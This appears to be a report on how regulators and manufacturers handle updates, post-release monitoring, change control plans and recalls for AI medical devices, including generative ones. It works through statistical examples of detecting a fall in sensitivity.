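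The Chamber disagrees with treating products for patients as riskier by default. It argues that the FDA should look at what happens between the output and the decision, including whether a qualified person checks the output. A tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is indeed less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose tonight. But the FDA's concern is justified for any product whose users act on the answer at home, where no qualified person checks it.

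The Chamber also rejects the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks under the intended conditions of use, and a statement of where the device is unreliable. Such tests would fit a safety case well because each result would support a definite claim. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and model developers, who would bear much of the cost of stricter rules, but also health care systems, which would have to use the products.

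Covington also notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes that US law already uses for medical devices. Until the FDA settles this, a manufacturer can estimate where its product falls on the grid but cannot tell what the agency would require as a result. The agency has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterwards.

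## Updates and monitoring after release

A medical AI product can become dangerous without anyone changing its code, as patients get older, hospitals buy new scanners, clerks switch to new diagnosis codes, and clinicians order tests earlier. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis model because Covid-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The model itself can also change when its maker retrains it or a supplier replaces the foundation model it runs on.

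### Changes in patients, disease and treatment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The remedy depends on what has changed.

Sometimes only the inputs change. A hospital might start sending X-rays from nursing homes to software trained mainly on images of people under 70. Pneumonia looks the same as before, but the training images included few lungs with old scars, so the software may confuse scars with pneumonia. Training on more images from older patients would probably help.

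The disease can also become more or less common. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia in summer and 5% in winter, and the model's probabilities are right in summer. If pneumonia produces the same signs all year, the clinic can correct each score without retraining the model:

$$\text{winter odds} = \text{summer odds} \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.01/0.99} \approx \text{summer odds} \times 5.2$$

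A patient with a summer score of 1.9% has a winter probability of about 9%. A system that clears everyone below 2% would send that patient home unless someone corrected the score for winter.

The relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can also change. If a new drug halves deaths from an infection, patients with the same age, blood pressure and test results as before are less likely to die than the model predicts. Adjusting for the mix of patients cannot correct this error, so developers have to update the model using outcomes recorded since the change.

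A successful model can change the data later used to retrain it. When an alert prompts early treatment, the flagged patients recover more often, and a model retrained on their records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. Pneumonia models in the 1990s similarly learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because patients with asthma had received more intensive care. Before reusing records for training, developers therefore need to know which patients triggered an alert and how staff responded.

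### Detecting a fall in sensitivity

A hospital can compare the software's inputs with the training data within days, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. But that comparison would not show the effect of the new drug at all. The hospital needs confirmed cases to find out whether the software still detects the disease.

Suppose the software found 90% of cases at release, and the hospital wants to know if its sensitivity has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it has happened. With *p*<sub>0</sub> as the old sensitivity and *p*<sub>1</sub> as the lower one, the number of confirmed cases it needs is about

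$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. At 1% prevalence, finding 69 cases requires following up about 6,900 patients.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases | Patients at 1% prevalence | Patients at 10% prevalence |
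|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 25,300 | 2,530 |
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 690 |
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 200 |

The formula slightly overstates how well the alarm works when numbers are small. With 69 cases, an alarm set at 12 or more misses would go off by chance 4% of the time and detect the fall 75% of the time.

A clinic that screens 50 people a day would need more than six months to see 6,900 patients, plus the time it takes for diagnoses to emerge. Meanwhile, the software would miss about 14 instead of seven of the 69 cases.

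Twenty clinics of that size could collect 69 cases in about seven working days by pooling their data. But pooling can hide a local failure. If sensitivity drops to 50% at one clinic and stays at 90% at the others, the average falls only to 88%, and the group would need about 1,470 cases to detect the change. The affected clinic could detect its own drop with eight cases, which it could collect in about three weeks. A manufacturer should therefore analyse the data both together and clinic by clinic.

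Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a group tests a new batch of cases every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The group can set a stricter threshold, but then it needs more cases to detect a real fall in performance.

All of this assumes the hospital follows up everyone. If it investigates only the patients the software flagged, it will confirm 55 cases, all caught by the software, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. Checking a random sample of cleared patients is better but inefficient for a rare disease. At 90% specificity, the software would clear about 6,200 people, and a sample of 600 would probably contain only one or two of the 14 missed cases. Linking the software's results to a cancer registry or to later hospital records would find more of the missed cases at less cost.

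### What to build in before release

A manufacturer that waits until after release to plan its monitoring may find that it never saved the data it needs. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a draft on planning for this earlier. The *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) divides a device's life into eight steps: planning and design, data collection, model building, validation, deployment, monitoring, evaluation of real-world performance, and withdrawal from use. Quality management, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity apply throughout. The draft is not a regulation, and each country can decide which parts to adopt.

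IMDRF separates continuous monitoring, which is often automated, from studies that answer a particular question. In one of its examples, monitoring shows a model working as expected, but clinicians frequently override it. The manufacturer would then have to investigate how the device fits into clinical work. The advice may arrive too late, or the clinicians may know something that the performance figures don't include.

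Updates and monitoring both depend on logs. The draft suggests recording inputs, outputs, times, users' actions and the model version, within the limits of privacy law. The version is especially important when hospitals retrain a model on their own patients' data, because without it an investigator cannot tell which model gave a dangerous answer. For generative devices, the draft adds records of prompts and responses, which can show that people are using a product for something it was not designed to do.

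The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring, but it often depends on hospitals for the data. Following up outcomes therefore requires a contract with the hospital, which should specify who will look up each patient's final diagnosis, how soon, and who will pay for the work.

IMDRF also wants manufacturers to set alarm thresholds in advance, including for clinically important subgroups, but lets them choose the figures. A manufacturer might investigate after ten misses in 69 cases, which would happen by chance about 15% of the time, and suspend the software after 12. It should immediately review any death that follows a missed case, even without a statistical signal.

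If an update makes the model worse, the manufacturer can restore the previous version, provided it has kept that version and tested that the switch works. But this does not help when the patients or treatments have changed, because the old version is the one that is failing. The hospital then has to be able to withdraw the software and return to its earlier procedure, with enough staff who can still do the work. The draft also suggests releasing an update to a few hospitals before the rest, which limits how many patients a bad update can reach.

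### Predetermined change control plans

Correcting a model can be slow if the manufacturer needs the regulator's permission for every significant change. In the United States, the manufacturer can ask for permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release the changes the plan covers without applying again for each one (Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued a further version in August 2025 (National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025)).

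A plan has three parts. The examples in the table are for hypothetical software that marks possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays for a radiologist to check.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the model to read images from two new X-ray machines |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Sensitivity must be at least 90% on each new machine and must not fall on the old ones |
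| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks | Images from the new machines might teach the model to overlook small collapses |

Under this plan, the maker could release a retrained model that passed every test, but not one that reached only 88% on a new machine. The plan also would not cover offering the software for children or letting it clear X-rays without a radiologist. Either would change the intended use, so the maker would have to apply again.

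A badly written protocol can allow performance to decline gradually. If it lets each version be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking a rule. The protocol should therefore require every version to be compared with the one the FDA originally assessed, using new test cases each time.

RAPS (2024) reported that the December 2024 guidance added a section on version control. Version control becomes harder when hospitals adapt their own copies, but IMDRF thinks a plan could cover those adaptations.

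Change control plans fit generative devices less well. The maker of a medical chatbot can plan to replace an outdated guideline in its document collection and rerun the questions that depend on it, but cannot describe a switch to a new foundation model in the same detail, because the new model may answer every question differently. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers a range of controls for changes to generative devices, from records in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before release (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

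Innolitics reports that the paper also suggests putting a changed device through the same benchmarks it passed before release. This is a sensible minimum, but a newer foundation model may have learned from web pages that contain the benchmark questions. Its score could then rise without its advice to patients becoming any safer, so the maker also needs some test questions that it has never published.

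### When a supplier changes the foundation model

A change control plan assumes that the device maker decides when the device changes. If the product sends its questions to another company's model over the internet, that company can change the model without warning. Even a change made for good reasons, such as fixing a security flaw or making the model refuse dangerous requests more often, could break a medical product that had worked well.

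A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of updates, as Hall Render advises, only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. If the supplier gives three months' notice and the maker needs five months to test a replacement, patients will have an untested product or none for two months. A maker can avoid surprises by running an openly available model on its own computers, but then it has to maintain and secure the model itself.

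Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device makers check for unannounced changes by running a fixed test every night and comparing the results with earlier ones. This would reveal a large change by morning but could miss a small one. If an update caused dangerous answers to one in 1,000 questions that the model used to answer safely, a test of 500 randomly chosen questions would probably include none of the affected ones. Repeating the same 500 every night would not help. Adding new questions each night would help, but clinicians or a reliable automated grader would have to judge the answers.

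Changes in a generative model are also hard to tell from ordinary variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. IMDRF recommends measures that allow for this variation. A maker could run each question several times before release to learn how much the answers vary, then look for later results outside that range.

The product also needs a fallback for when a test fails. If the old version is still available, the product can return to it. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the product should stop giving advice and pass patients to staff who know they are taking over. According to Covington, the FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to detect and respond to these updates.

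### Recalls and malfunction reports

Recall records show some of the ways AI medical devices fail in use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

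The last finding supports testing before release, but it does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps partly because they sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. An "AI-enabled device" can be a whole scanner, and a recall for a faulty cable or an ordinary software bug counts the same as one for a model's mistake. The other 890 devices may not all be sound, because a model that misses a few more tumours each year may never attract enough attention for a recall.

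Individual injury reports are even harder to interpret. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, covered the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to the system in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

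Reuters found from the reports that at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI had contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that the system was in use during the operations, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to the injuries.

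The increase in reports justifies an investigation but does not show that the AI caused any of the injuries. The FDA warns that such reports may be incomplete and cannot be used to determine causes. Surgeons also injure arteries in sinus operations done without AI, and they may have used the system in many more operations after 2021. A lawsuit or news story can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

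To find out whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need to know how many operations took place before and after the change, since 100 reports from 100,000 operations would be a lower rate than eight from 5,000. For each injury, they would also need to know which software version was running, whether the AI features were on, and how far the instrument's position on the screen was from its true position. A log could record most of this, although the true position might have to come from a later scan.

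### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It includes recommendations on how manufacturers should describe their plans for monitoring a device when they apply to sell it (24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA put the final version on its secondary list of priorities for the fiscal year ending September 2026 (FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). On 1 October 2026 it moved the final version to the top list for the following year, which also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The 2025 guidance was therefore still a draft, and manufacturers do not yet know its final recommendations.

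Industry groups want monitoring requirements to distinguish more between devices. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, opposes a universal monitoring requirement and argues that existing quality rules already offer strong ways to check devices after release, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed is right that software measuring the angle of a bone needs less monitoring than a chatbot. But Lenz points out that under the existing rules, a design change triggers new verification after release. If patients or treatments change but the design does not, the rules may not prompt anyone to retest the device.

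### Less evidence before release

According to the discussion paper, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release. This monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of a sample of real cases, and checks for declining performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI medical devices authorised, argues strongly for monitoring after release. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring can find failures that no earlier study would have predicted, and a company can better afford it once it has income from sales.

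The case for the trade is best when patients currently have no good alternative, because delaying a useful device also harms them. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have met it. The number of people it affects before the maker withdraws the device is roughly

$$\text{patients affected} = V \times e \times T$$

where *V* is the number of relevant patients a year, *e* is the additional error rate and *T* is the time in years needed to detect the fault and act. Consider a triage chatbot that misses 1% more urgent cases than receptionists do. If 100 hospitals with 1,000 urgent cases a year each adopt it at once, and detection takes six months, it will miss 500 more cases. If only three hospitals use it during that time, it will miss 15. The smaller release would take longer to produce the same evidence, so the maker might have to keep it small for more than six months.

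When a fault takes years to become visible, as with a missed slow-growing cancer, *T* is too large for this to work. The trade also works poorly for rare deaths, because even complete follow-up may produce too few cases to distinguish a dangerous device from bad luck. Without a comparison group, monitoring can show that a device is getting worse but not whether it was ever better than ordinary care.

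Manufacturers also have less reason to look for problems once a product is earning money. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others. Unless each task is assigned to one party, every party can assume that another is doing it.

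The FDA may not have the power to enforce monitoring after release. Its paper leaves open whether its ideas fit within existing law, and Lenz thinks those on monitoring may require new authority. She also says the agency has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier evidence, but in her experience has been reluctant to do it. That reluctance seems reasonable if the FDA cannot make a company finish its follow-up or withdraw a device whose results are missing.

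The US FDA's TEMPO pilot already goes further than the proposal. It lets companies collect data from real patients while exempt from the usual pre-release authorisation, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The results could indicate how complete follow-up is when a company depends on it, if the FDA also publishes how many patients dropped out and what happened to them.

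A regulator can reasonably accept less evidence before release for a device that is low on the FDA's risk grid and whose errors staff notice quickly and can correct. It should still require a small first release, nearly complete follow-up, and a date on which permission expires unless the company has delivered the results. If a device can kill someone before anyone notices the error, the maker should provide the evidence before release.
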